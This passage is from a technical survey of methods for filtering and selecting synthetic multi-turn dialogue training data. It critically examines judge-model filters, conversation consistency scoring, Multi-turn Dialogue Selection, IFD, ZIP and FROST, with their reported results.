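A conversation fails if reading it makes any attribute in the speakers' profiles less likely. Suppose a model gives "I am a vegetarian" a probability of 5% for a random person. If the speaker praises a steak dinner, the probability might fall to 0.1%, and the conversation fails. If nobody mentions food, it stays at 5% and the conversation passes, although the student learns nothing about this attribute from it. If the speaker buys steak for a relative, the probability might fall to 4%, and the conversation fails even though buying it doesn't contradict being a vegetarian. In practice, the critic doesn't compute these probabilities. Its prompt contains instructions, the two profiles and examples of unfaithful conversations.

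In a test with 200 pairs of people, human raters tried to tell a generated conversation from a human-written one shown beside it. They succeeded 17.2% of the time after one round and 8.8% after three. Faithfulness did not improve, with raters judging 78.5% of the conversations faithful after the first round, 80.5% after the second and 76.6% after the third.

About a fifth of the conversations were unfaithful even after the critic's filtering. The loop itself may explain the flat trend in faithfulness. The votes are based on depth and similar qualities, while faithfulness only determines which conversations are eligible, so a very faithful conversation has no advantage over one that barely passes. A model that misses a contradiction when writing may also miss it when checking. Jandaghi and colleagues did not train a student without the critic, so the critic's effect on downstream performance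 is unknown.

### Tool calls and source documents

Tool calls are the easiest specification to check, because a program can test part of the match. If the bank's assistant calls a function to freeze a card, code can confirm that the function exists and that the call includes a card number of the right length, but it can't determine whether the customer wanted the card frozen.

*Quality Matters* (Iskander, Tolmach and colleagues, 2024) checked generated tool-use data against written correctness criteria and measured how much an example helped a model when included in the prompt. Student models trained on the validated data did better than those trained on unvalidated data, even with fewer examples.

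A more recent pipeline from Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, covers single requests. It chooses the function and its values first and then writes a request to match, which Greenstein and colleagues found gives better agreement than the reverse order. A judge model applies a different test to each type of call:

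- One call: the request naturally leads to this call with these values.
- Several independent calls: the request needs all of them, and its text supplies every value.
- A chain of calls: every value comes from the request or from the output of an earlier call.
- A call with a value left out on purpose: the request justifies the call but lacks the missing value.

Whether a call is correct also depends on the other functions available. Greenstein and colleagues give the student a list of similar functions to choose from, and a judge removes any that could answer the request as well as the correct one. If the bank's list contained both "freeze card" and "block card", the student might be learning from an arbitrary label.

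Before the team tightened its prompts and thresholds, 20% to 50% of the raw output at some stages failed automatic checks or an informal manual review. At those rates, three stages in a row would leave 13% to 51% of the output usable. Greenstein and colleagues call the filters essential, but their ablation compares several rounds of generation with a single round and does not remove the filters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.2% on a function-calling benchmark after training on their data, against 77.8% and 77.1% after training on equally large samples of two earlier datasets. In samples of 100 requests, all three datasets were about equally correct, so cleaner labels probably don't explain the lead.

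Source documents fall between tool calls and personas in how much a program can check. A program can confirm that a date or an amount in a reply also appears in the document, but checking a paraphrased claim takes a language model. Asking the model about each claim separately helps. The developer should also tell the model whether an omission counts as a fault, a point on which the human and model ratings in *MIND* differed.

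### When the filter discards a correct label

Filters also make mistakes, and few projects measure how often. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) did so in *PADMÉ* for conversations between a customer-service assistant and a simulated customer. They generated pairs of conversations for the same task and instructed the assistant to perform at a different level in each, for example "bad" and "good" on friendliness. The label records which conversation should be better. The data is for testing judge models, not training a student, but the filter works the same way.

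Two judge models, Nemotron Lightning 3.5 and then gpt-oss-120b, each chose the better conversation without seeing the label. If either disagreed with the label, the pipeline discarded the pair and retried up to twice. This produced 1,000 pairs from 1,673 attempts for $23.63.

Six people then compared 150 pairs from the first attempts, with three people judging each pair. Their majority vote agreed with the label for 73.3% of the pairs before filtering and 84.6% after. Nemotron removed 36 pairs, 14 of which were labeled correctly. The larger gpt-oss-120b removed ten more, eight of which were labeled correctly, so adding it barely changed the accuracy.

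| Criterion | Label right before | Label right after | Pairs removed | Removed pairs with a right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 90% | 93% | 8 | 6 |
| Task resolution | 68% | 78% | 14 | 6 |
| Communication clarity | 62% | 81% | 24 | 10 |
| All | 73% | 85% | 46 | 22 |

Almost half of the removed pairs had a correct label, according to the human votes. But the three people were unanimous on only 51% of the pairs, so some of these 22 labels may have been wrong. The three also saw no pairs from the second and third attempts, which supplied 230 of the final 1,000. Those pairs came from tasks where the judges had already rejected at least one pair, so their labels may be less accurate.

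For task resolution, Chang and colleagues could also compare the labels with a program that checks whether the assistant made the right changes to the database. Among the 329 pairs they kept for this criterion, the program scored the supposedly better conversation higher in 49 and lower in nine. It scored both conversations the same in the other 271, so this exact check could test only a small share of the labels.

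Whether a filter like this is worth using depends on how many labels are wrong to begin with. In the 150 pairs, the two judges removed 24 of the 40 wrong labels (60%) and 22 of the 110 right ones (20%). If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, the same judges would leave a set with an accuracy of

0.8(1 − e) / [0.8(1 − e) + 0.4e].

When the share of wrong labels, *e*, is 40/150, this gives the 85% accuracy that Chang and colleagues measured after filtering. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, filtering would raise accuracy from 95% to 97% but discard 22% of the data, and 86% of the discarded pairs would have had the right label. A developer can estimate *e* by reading 100 generated dialogues before building the filter.

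## Selecting whole conversations instead of single turns

A dialogue can match its label and its source and still be inconsistent across turns. In the bank example, the assistant promises a new card in five working days and later says it will arrive tomorrow. Each reply is polite, clear and relevant, so a judge model that scores one exchange at a time might give both full marks.

### What an average of turn scores leaves out

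Suppose a dialogue has *T* exchanges, each made up of a user message Qₜ and a reply Aₜ. A judge scores each exchange alone with a function *f*, and the dialogue's score is the average:

(1/T) Σ f(Qₜ, Aₜ).

This number stays the same if someone shuffles the exchanges, or swaps one of them for an equally good exchange from another conversation. It therefore doesn't reflect drift, repetition or contradiction, which depend on how the exchanges relate to each other. For example, an assistant that gives the same correct explanation three times gets three good scores.

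By default, the testing toolkit *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) takes the lowest turn score instead, but this doesn't help with the new card because both replies would still get full marks.

The judge needs to see the earlier turns. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) compared GPT-4o's conversation scores with human ratings. When GPT-4o saw only the latest message and reply, the rank correlation was 0.57 on MT-Bench, whose conversations have two user turns, and 0.49 on the longer conversations of MultiChallenge. When it also saw the earlier turns, the correlations rose to 0.66 and 0.61.

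How turn scores are combined also matters, because a conversation that gets worse can have the same average score as one that improves. Shil and Samui's own scoring method gives later turns more weight and adds a term for the trend in scores. When they replaced the weights with a plain average, the method's correlation with human ratings on MultiChallenge fell from 0.74 to 0.70.

High scores on other criteria can also hide a contradiction, as averaging hid the £84 payment. In an example from *SKG-Eval*, an assistant first says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, and three replies later says that it has no effect. The later reply gets 0.80 for relevance, 1 for its connection to earlier topics and 0.05 for logical consistency. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 0.615, just above the pass mark of 0.60. Shil and Samui therefore cap the total at 0.40 whenever logical consistency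 falls below 0.60. This rule is blunt, because it should also fail a reply in between that calls carbohydrates the preferred fuel source, which contradicts nothing but gets 0.55 for consistency. The example nevertheless reports that reply as a pass.

When a judge gives the whole conversation one score, the problem is instead leniency. Shil and Samui had six models hold conversations designed to test for contradiction and drift, and a judge that saw the full history gave the models average scores between 0.951 and 0.994 out of 1. Scores this similar are of little use for filtering.

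Turn scores may still be good enough for some purposes. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that average turn scores closely tracked whole-conversation scores when Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the safety of chatbots' replies in mental-health conversations. The finding may not extend to the faults discussed here, because a rater can often recognize a dangerous reply on its own but needs two replies to find a contradiction.

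### Scoring each reply in its context

*ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan et al., 2025), which is mainly about generating multi-turn training data, includes prompts for judging a reply against the conversation before it. The judge receives the assistant's role, the setting, the conversation so far and one new reply. It rates the reply's consistency with these from 1 to 10, based on flow, coherence and adherence to the main topic, and outputs only the number. The prompts don't cover whether the reply is correct or useful, so a reply that stays on topic but mentions a payment that was never made could score well.

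The team also tested whether this kind of consistency matters in training data. They used ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between real people and ChatGPT, so the dialogues are only partly generated. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on three sets of about 10,000 dialogues, one with low consistency, one with high consistency and one chosen at random. Language models graded the results out of 10.

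| Training dialogues | Consistency of replies | Single-turn tasks | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low consistency | 5.33 | 6.60 | 6.86 |
| Random | 6.55 | 7.61 | 7.81 |
| High consistency | 6.70 | 8.04 | 8.03 |

Training on the low-consistency dialogues clearly hurt performance, but the high-consistency ones were only slightly better than random ones. The 0.22-point gain on multi-turn tasks came entirely from one of three task types, which has only 70 turns. On the other two, which have 720 turns in total, the random dialogues scored 0.01 points higher. A score like this is probably more useful for discarding the worst dialogues than for ranking the rest.

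### How Multi-turn Dialogue Selection works

Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of selection methods on pools of dialogues. They also propose their own method, Multi-turn Dialogue Selection (MDS), which picks a fixed number of dialogues in two stages, one for coverage and one for quality.

The coverage stage has four steps:

1. Convert each user message into an embedding and average the embeddings, which gives one list of numbers per dialogue.
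2. Sort the dialogues into 1,000 clusters of similar averages.
3. Within each cluster, pick dialogues one at a time, always taking the one with the highest value of 0.5*s* − 0.5*r*. Here *s* is the dialogue's cosine similarity to the centre of the cluster, and *r* is its highest similarity to any dialogue already picked from that cluster.
4. Stop when half of the cluster has been through.

The rule in step 3 trades representativeness against redundancy. Suppose a cluster contains conversations about lost cards, and MDS has already picked one. A very typical candidate (*s* = 0.95) that nearly copies the first pick (*r* = 0.98) scores −0.015. A less typical candidate (*s* = 0.80) that differs more from the first pick (*r* = 0.60) scores 0.10, so MDS selects the second candidate.

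Li and colleagues use only the user's messages because assistants' replies contain stock phrases that could make unrelated dialogues look alike. They call the average embedding a "trajectory", but averaging removes the order of the messages, so a dialogue that moves from a disputed charge to budgeting apps has the same embedding as one with the same messages in reverse order. This stage spreads the selection over many subjects but doesn't check for drift.

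In the quality stage, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, reads the remaining dialogues one exchange at a time. It lists the entities (key names and things) in the question and in the answer. It also scores the answer's form: 2 if the format suits the question, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it clearly doesn't. Its prompt includes an instruction to ignore whether the answer is correct. MDS discards dialogues whose average form score is below 1.0, so a four-exchange dialogue with two answers scored 2 and two scored 0 still passes.

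MDS then ranks the surviving dialogues by an entity score. For the answer in exchange *t*, let Eₜ be the entities it names, Uₜ the entities the user has mentioned so far, and Pₜ the entities in earlier answers. The score is

entₜ = |Eₜ ∩ Uₜ| / |Eₜ| + |Eₜ ∖ Pₜ| / |Eₜ|.

The first term is the share of the answer's entities that came from the user, which rewards staying on topic. The second is the share that appears in no earlier answer, which rewards new information. An answer with no entities scores 0, and the dialogue's score is the average of its exchanges' scores.

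For example, a customer travelling in Spain asks about a lost debit card. The answer names four entities: the debit card, Spain, the bank's app and a £5 fee. The customer has mentioned two of them. An earlier answer had already named the debit card, so the other three are new. The score is 2/4 + 3/4 = 1.25, out of a maximum of 2.

Finally, each cluster gets places in the training set in proportion to its original size, and the dialogues with the highest entity scores fill them. In a pool of 54,456 dialogues, the average cluster has 54 members, of which 27 reach the quality stage and 10 end up in a training set of 10,000. This last step doesn't check for redundancy, so two similar dialogues that both survived the coverage stage can both be selected.

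### The pools and the competing methods

Li and colleagues selected 10,000 dialogues from each of two pools. One was the 54,456 Baize conversations, which average about four exchanges.

The other pool contained 66,948 conversations from a banking corpus published by Talkmap. Talkmap's *Banking 300k Dataset Overview* describes the corpus as 300,000 synthetic customer-service conversations, but it doesn't name the generator or explain the method. It also places the conversations in the telecoms industry, apparently by mistake, since Talkmap publishes a separate telecoms corpus. Some messages have dropped or garbled words, like an automatic transcript of a phone call. Talkmap lists 5.53 million messages, or about 18 per conversation. Li and colleagues' conversations average about ten, so they are probably not a random sample of the corpus.

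The student models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Li and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They averaged the results over five runs.

Li and colleagues tested the student models trained on Baize with three sets of conversations: MT-Eval, 1,000 dialogues from *ConsistentChat*, and TopDial, where the assistant has to steer the user towards a target such as a particular film. They used four measures on each set. Two are grades out of 10 from GPT-4o, one mainly for the reply itself and one for how well it fits the conversation. The other two compare the reply with a reference reply, by the entities they share (an F1 score) and by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Li and colleagues ranked the methods from 1 to 10 on each of the 12 measures and averaged the ranks.

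| Method | How it chooses dialogues | Average rank, Llama | Average rank, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | Coverage stage, then quality stage | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| CC-Score | Qwen3 32B with the *ConsistentChat* prompts | 4.58 | 4.75 |
| SuperFiltering | A small model's estimate of how hard each instruction is | 4.92 | 5.33 |
| No further training | Uses none | 5.00 | 7.25 |
| Rethinking | A single-turn selector from the 2024 work of Xia and colleagues | 5.50 | 5.75 |
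| ZIP | How little the chosen text can be compressed | 5.58 | 6.17 |
| All data | Uses the whole pool | 5.67 | 7.25 |
| DialScore | Qwen3 32B gives each dialogue one score from 1 to 10 | 6.00 | 4.67 |
| Random | A random 10,000 | 6.92 | 5.58 |
| Rules | Short replies, repetition and vocabulary | 7.00 | 5.67 |

SuperFiltering, Rethinking and ZIP were designed for single exchanges, so Li and colleagues scored each exchange and combined the scores into one score per dialogue. CC-Score uses the *ConsistentChat* prompts unchanged, although those prompts have slots for a character and a setting, or for a target and a user profile, and ordinary Baize conversations don't include this information.

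MDS ranked first with both students, but the order of the other methods was much less stable. DialScore, the plain judge score, ranked eighth of ten with Llama, behind no training, and second with Qwen. It beat random selection with both students, but by less than one rank.

### How large the gains are

An average rank reflects how often a method beats the others, but not by how much. MDS beat random selection on all 12 measures with both students, which would be unlikely if MDS had no effect. But its lead in GPT-4o's grades ranged from 0.06 to 0.54 points out of 10, averaging 0.20 for Llama and 0.16 for Qwen. On one of the MT-Eval grades, all ten Llama results fall between 7.99 and 8.16.

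Gaps this small are hard to interpret. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use tools, doesn't treat small differences in the second decimal place of its judge scores as meaningful, because a one-step change on a small fraction of dialogues can produce them. GPT-4o's grades here average four whole numbers, so a gap of 0.06 is equivalent to one of the four moving by one point on about a quarter of the replies, which a user would hardly notice. Li and colleagues report no spread across the five runs, but the untrained Llama model scored 6.73 on the *ConsistentChat* set in one of their comparisons and 6.70 in another, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

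The two students also aren't separate tests of the selection, since both trained on the same 10,000 dialogues. If the five runs reused a single random subset, an unusually good or bad draw could account for part of the gap between MDS and random selection.

No people rated the replies. Li and colleagues regraded everything with Qwen3 32B, which agreed with GPT-4o on 92.1% of pairwise preferences and ranked the methods similarly (a correlation of 0.89). This rules out a quirk of GPT-4o but not a preference that both models share. The entity measure doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but it isn't fully independent of MDS, which selects dialogues by counting entities.

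The results on TopDial make it unclear whether to train on this data at all. With Llama, the first GPT-4o grade was 7.12 without training, 6.61 after training on all the data, 6.58 with random dialogues and 7.12 with MDS. On the second grade, MDS scored 6.48, below the untrained model's 6.68. With Qwen, every fine-tuned student did worse than the untrained model on both grades. The first grade fell from 7.71 to 7.14 with all the data and to 7.32 with MDS, so selection reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

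Baize's age probably explains some of this. ChatGPT wrote the conversations in 2023, and both students are newer models that had already been trained on better data. The comparison may therefore mostly measure which old dialogues do the least harm. A pool from a current generator would have different faults, and these results don't show how much MDS would gain on it.

In the banking experiment, the training data and the 1,000 test dialogues came from the same corpus, and every kind of training helped. These are the grades for fit with the conversation and the entity scores, with figures that match the Llama student:

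| Training data | GPT-4o grade | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.184 |
| Random | 6.42 | 0.313 |
| All data | 6.58 | 0.354 |
| CC-Score | 6.64 | 0.319 |
| MDS | 6.72 | 0.351 |

MDS roughly matched the full pool's entity score with 15% of the dialogues and got a slightly better grade. Random selection did worse than using everything, so the extra dialogues were useful here. The test dialogues are also generated, so the experiment can't show how the student would handle real customers.

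### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues removed parts of MDS and retrained the Llama student on Baize. The grades below again measure fit with the conversation, and the last row shows random selection for comparison.

| Version | MT-Eval grade | MT-Eval entity F1 | TopDial grade | TopDial entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MDS | 7.52 | 0.584 | 6.48 | 0.173 |
| Coverage stage only | 7.38 | 0.580 | 6.30 | 0.157 |
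| Quality stage only | 7.44 | 0.576 | 6.46 | 0.162 |
| No clusters | 7.44 | 0.570 | 6.26 | 0.145 |
| No form threshold | 7.42 | 0.574 | 6.46 | 0.148 |
| Random selection | 7.41 | 0.558 | 6.20 | 0.140 |

The quality stage alone accounted for nearly all of the gain in the TopDial grade. The coverage stage alone raised the entity scores but did no better than random selection on the MT-Eval grade.

The effect of the form threshold is harder to explain. Wrong forms were very rare in the selected dialogues, so removing the threshold should have changed little, yet the entity score on TopDial fell from 0.173 to 0.148. Either the threshold removes dialogues that are bad in some other way, or the score can vary that much by chance.

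The number of clusters also seems to matter a lot. The student did best on almost every measure with 1,000 clusters, the default. If performance peaked around 1,000, it should rise steadily towards that point, but the student did worse on all four TopDial measures with 500 clusters than with 100. Li and colleagues compared cluster counts on the same three benchmarks they used for the main results. If they chose 1,000 for its scores there, they partly fitted the method to the tests.

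When each of the other cluster settings (100, 500, 1,500 and 2,000) replaces the default in the Llama ranking, the published scores give MDS an average rank between 2.67 and 3.58. MDS would still have come first every time, but with a much smaller lead than the 1.25 against 4.58 it has with the default.

### What kind of dialogues it keeps

In their error analysis, Li and colleagues compared the dialogues that only MDS selected with those that only a competing method selected. GPT-4o found no fault in 86% to 87.5% of the MDS dialogues and 77% to 82.5% of the others. On average, topic drift was 3.4 percentage points less common in the MDS dialogues, and unsupported claims were 2.5 points less common. The difference in unsupported claims came almost entirely from the comparisons with Rethinking and SuperFiltering, which score single exchanges. It was at most half a point in the comparisons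 with CC-Score and DialScore.

Li and colleagues report 1,000 dialogues per set, but the samples may be smaller, because every percentage is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be with 200 dialogues. With 200, each difference in the share of clean dialogues has a margin of error of about seven points, as large as most of the differences. The analysis also leaves out random selection, so it doesn't show whether MDS dialogues are cleaner than the pool they came from.

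Li and colleagues also compared the methods on long conversations. The methods did about equally well on the first three turns of MT-Eval. All of them did worse after the tenth turn, where MDS had an entity score of 0.554, compared with 0.538 for ZIP and 0.536 for DialScore. Few turns come that late, because MT-Eval has only 130 dialogues, averaging 7.3 turns. This comparison also omits random selection.

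Li and colleagues also tested how much the order of the exchanges matters in the dialogues that MDS selected, using a score based on how far each answer reuses earlier entities and adds new ones. Shuffling the exchanges lowered the score only from 0.599 to 0.596, while separating the questions from their answers lowered it to 0.547. Among the fifth of dialogues that refer back to earlier turns the most, swapping neighbouring exchanges lowered it from 0.614 to 0.602. They did not train a student on the shuffled versions. The small effect of shuffling suggests that most of these short dialogues would score about as well in another order, or that lists of entities capture little of what connects one turn to the next.

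### Contradictions

On average, GPT-4o found contradictions in 2.9% of the MDS dialogues and 3.3% of the others, but contradictions were more common in the MDS set in two of the four comparisons. Li and colleagues suspect that MDS favours longer, richer dialogues, which offer more chances for contradiction.

Another possible reason is that the entity formula rewards new details even when they contradict earlier ones. When the assistant says that the card will arrive in five working days and later says "tomorrow", the second answer adds a new entity and raises the score. Correctly repeating "five working days" would have added nothing for novelty. The invented £84 payment also counts as new information. The user-mention term counteracts this only when the invented detail replaces something the customer brought up.

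To catch the conflict, a filter must take into account that a card can have only one arrival date. Shil and Samui's *SKG-Eval* does this by having a language model extract facts from each reply as a subject, a relation and a value, and mark whether each fact can have several values at once. A program then compares each new fact with earlier ones about the same subject. It flags "new card, arrives in, five working days" and "new card, arrives, tomorrow" because the relations are similar but the values differ, and only one value is allowed. If the customer has asked for a change in the meantime, the program leaves the old fact out of the comparison.

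On a test of contradictions and drift, this method averaged an F1 score of 79.8, compared with 60.4 for GPT-4o with the full history and 47.8 for GPT-4o without it. The test favours the method because Shil and Samui built its six conversations around the types of error their program looks for. They used the method to evaluate chat models and did not train a student model on dialogues it had filtered. The method needs one extra language-model call per turn to extract the facts.

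Another approach is to select dialogues where later turns depend on earlier ones, so that the student has to learn to look back. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) keeps only dialogues of 8 to 32 turns in which some user message and an earlier utterance satisfy

0.6 · sim + 0.4 · e^(−0.15 · gap) > 0.6.

Here sim is how similar the two turns are in meaning, and gap is the number of turns between them. The rule is meant to find dialogues that force the model to retrieve information from far back, but the second term shrinks as the gap grows. Neighbouring turns pass with a similarity of 0.43, whereas turns ten apart need 0.85, so almost any long dialogue that stays on one subject for two turns would qualify. A developer who wants a student model to remember that the customer said eight turns ago that they lost the card in Spain should require a minimum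 gap instead.

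## Using signals from the model being trained

The filters described so far give a dialogue the same score whichever model will train on it. But a student model that already explains how to freeze a card gains little from another good explanation, while a weaker student might gain a lot. Some methods therefore use measurements from the student, such as the probability it gives to each reply. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from single-turn data, code or maths.

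### Instruction-following difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much a question helps a model to predict the answer. The score compares two perplexities. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(y | x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the question and the earlier part of the answer. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from. The IFD score is

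IFD = PPL(y | x) / PPL(y),

where PPL(y) is the perplexity of the same answer without the question.

Suppose a customer asks how to freeze a card, and the assistant answers "Freeze it in Settings". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability with the question | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| in | 1/4 | 1/4 |
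| Settings | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 |

The IFD score is 4/8 = 0.5. The method discards examples that score 1 or more, because the question doesn't help there and probably doesn't match the answer. From the rest it keeps the highest scores, on the theory that the student still has to learn how to get from those questions to those answers. (Pointwise V-information, used earlier to check labels, favours the opposite end, where the input says most about the label.)

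The 2023 version divides the average losses instead of the perplexities, which gives ln 4 / ln 8 = 0.67 in the example. A score below 1 on one version is always below 1 on the other, but the two versions can rank examples differently. An answer whose loss falls from 3 to 2 scores 0.67 on the loss version and 0.37 on the perplexity version, while an answer whose loss falls from 1 to 0.5 scores 0.50 on the loss version and 0.61 on the perplexity version. Comparing published thresholds therefore requires knowing which version each project used.

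The team tested the score on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 generated single-turn examples. They trained LLaMA 7B on the 5% with the highest scores. Three people compared its replies to 100 requests with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca, and it won 49, lost 26 and tied 25. Random subsets of 5% to 15% did worse than the full set. But training on the selected data also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 41.7 to 36.5. Ivison and colleagues later found much the same pattern on a larger scale.

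The selected examples help explain this pattern. "Write a story" was the most common type of request in the top 5%, and "rewrite a sentence" was the most common in the bottom 5%. The bank's pool would probably split similarly. A reply that correctly reads back the customer's details is easy to predict from the conversation, so it would score low, even though a bank assistant needs to do this.

*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) points out two other weaknesses of the score. If the question raises the log-probability of every token by only 0.01, the score is 0.99, which is close to the top of the permitted range even though the question barely affects the answer. Replacing "average" with "mean" in the question can also lower the score sharply. The *T-SHIRT* method scores only the tokens that the question affects most. It also adds small random changes to the text's embeddings and ranks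 examples higher if their scores stay high and stable.

### Cheaper scores from GPT-2 and from compression

Scoring a large pool with the student takes time, so *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, as the scorer instead. On three single-turn datasets, GPT-2's IFD rankings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 with those of the student, Llama 2 7B. GPT-2 scored Alpaca in 8 minutes, compared with 161 for the student.

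Despite a correlation of 0.8, only 24% to 42% of the examples were the same when each model picked its top 5%, and the difference affected the student. GPT-4 compared students trained on 5% of Alpaca with one trained on all of it. Each student's score was 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons, so 1 is a draw.

| How they chose the 5% | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest perplexity, from GPT-2 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.94 |
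| Highest IFD below 1, from GPT-2 | 1.13 |
| Highest IFD below 1, from Llama 2 7B | 1.30 |

The first row shows why the method divides by the answer's own perplexity. Without that step, it tends to select text that is strange in itself, and the student performs much worse.

ZIP, from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Law*, uses no language model at all. It runs an ordinary file compressor and computes a compression ratio, the size of the text before compression divided by its size afterwards. Repetitive text compresses well and has a high ratio, so ZIP looks for a subset with a low one. It repeats three steps until the subset is large enough:

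1. Take the examples with the lowest ratios on their own.
2. Compress each of these together with everything already selected, and keep those that give the lowest combined ratio.
3. Build a small batch from them one at a time, always adding the example that keeps the batch's ratio lowest, and add the batch to the selection.

For example, suppose the selected bank dialogues take up 1,000 kilobytes and compress to 400, a ratio of 2.5. A new 4-kilobyte dialogue full of stock phrases might add 1 kilobyte to the compressed file, which raises the ratio to 2.504. Another of the same size with fewer stock phrases might add 2 kilobytes and lower the ratio to 2.498, so ZIP would choose the second dialogue.

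ZIP's rationale comes from training, since a language model's loss also measures how well the model could compress the text. But ZIP doesn't measure what the student model has already learned. Yin and colleagues' argument for it assumes that average quality stays the same whichever examples are selected. Garbled text compresses badly, so ZIP would favour it, and a developer should remove such text first.

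Both methods are now mainly baselines, as in the MDS experiments on Baize and banking dialogues. Some projects still filter with IFD. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes keeping the top tenth of a translation pool, about 1.75 million examples.

### When a hard example is a wrong one

A reply can be hard to predict because it teaches something new or because it is wrong. When the bank assistant invents an £84 payment, nothing in the conversation predicts "£84", so the mistake raises the IFD score.

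Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, found signs of this problem in about 310,000 generated coding examples. A 6.7-billion-parameter coding model trained on the quarter with the best IFD scores got 72.0% on HumanEval and 64.8% on MBPP, another coding test. The same model got 73.8% and 68.5% when trained on a random quarter, and 78.0% and 71.7% when trained on the full set. IFD also did worse than random selection on a second set of generated code, but results on maths data were mixed.

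They suggest measuring the reverse, which is how much the answer helps a model predict the question. Examples at both extremes were bad. In one, the question was "Hi!" and the answer began "compensated, let's get you the help you need". In another, the question asked how to convert a "gritty sulla matrix", and the answer repeated this nonsense, which made the question easy to guess. Their final method keeps examples that rank high on this measure for a strong model and low for a weak one. With a quarter of the data, it scored 77.4% on HumanEval and 71.4% on MBPP. But the opposite rule, which should have picked worse examples, scored 71.3% and 74.9%, better than the full set. This casts doubt on their explanation for why the method works. Each result also comes from the best checkpoint of a single run.

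The share of the pool kept also matters. *ResoFilter* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) applied SuperFiltering to generated maths problems and tested Llama 2 7B on GSM8K. Training on the highest-scoring quarter gave 39.7%, against 55.3% for a random quarter. Training on the highest-scoring three quarters gave 65.3%, against 59.8% for a random three quarters and 57.3% for the full set. Discarding the easiest examples therefore helped, but training only on the hardest lowered accuracy sharply. With Gemma 2 2B, the hardest quarter also gave poor results, but the larger subsets did no better than random ones.

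Some developers exclude the examples with the lowest and highest perplexity. One baseline in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) keeps those between the 30th and 60th percentiles.

### FROST: comparing generated data with real data

Real examples give a way to tell generated examples that are new from those that are wrong. FROST (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026, *Let Training Guide Selection*) tests whether training on a generated example would also make the student better on real ones.

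It uses gradients. The gradient of an example has one number for each parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. A small training step on a generated example *s*, with learning rate η, reduces the loss on real data by about

η · (g_real · g_s),

where the dot multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and the real gradient is (2, 1). A generated example with gradient (1, 1) has a product of 3, so training on it should help with real data. One with gradient (−1, 0.5) has a product of −1.5 and should hurt.

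FROST filters during training:

1. For about the first 5% of training, update the student on real data only, while scoring generated batches to build up a history.
2. At each later step, take a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones. Average the real gradient with those from earlier steps, giving recent steps more weight.
3. Score each generated example by the product of its gradient with this average.
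4. Compare the batch's mean score with those of recent batches. If it is between 0.025 standard deviations below their average and 1 above, keep the whole batch.
5. Otherwise, drop the examples in the lowest quarter of scores and any that are unusually high.

Dropping the highest scores can help because a very large gradient raises the score and also makes the approximation less reliable. In an experiment with images, batches from the highest range gave a better early peak than batches from the middle range, but after 30 steps their accuracy was 57.2%, against 59.9% for the middle range.

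FROST's cutoffs are relative, so it doesn't remove exactly the examples that pull training in the wrong direction. It keeps an example with a negative score if the batch passes step 4, and it can remove one with a positive score if that example is in the lowest quarter of a batch that fails.

Wu and colleagues tested FROST on text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B on 8,659 human-written pairs and 34,636 generated ones, and measured how often its queries returned the right result on real questions.

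| Training data | Share of generated data dropped | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 100% | 57.1% |
| Real and all generated | 0% | 64.8% |
| Real and random generated | 20.4% | 64.1% |
| Real and generated, with GREATS (an earlier gradient method) | 20.4% | 65.3% |
| Real and generated, with FROST | 20.4% | 65.7% |

The generated data added 7.7 points before any filtering. FROST added another 0.9 and scored 1.6 points above the matched random subset. The test has 1,034 questions, so FROST's two gains amount to about nine and 17 questions, and with one score per method they could be due to chance. Applying step 5 to every batch lowered the score to 63.1%, below the score for random deletion, though that version also dropped more data (32%).

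Each example in this test was one question with one query, not a dialogue. A dialogue would have a single gradient averaged over all its replies, which could hide a bad reply, as averaged reward-model scores can. Wu and colleagues did not try scoring each reply separately.

FROST may be more useful when the generated data does harm. Wu and colleagues also used it on an advertising model at Meta, where adding all the generated data made the prediction error 0.211% higher than using real data alone. With FROST, the error was 0.096% lower than that baseline. Dropping 70% of the generated data at random left it 0.023% higher.

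### ReSURE: lowering the weight of unreliable dialogues

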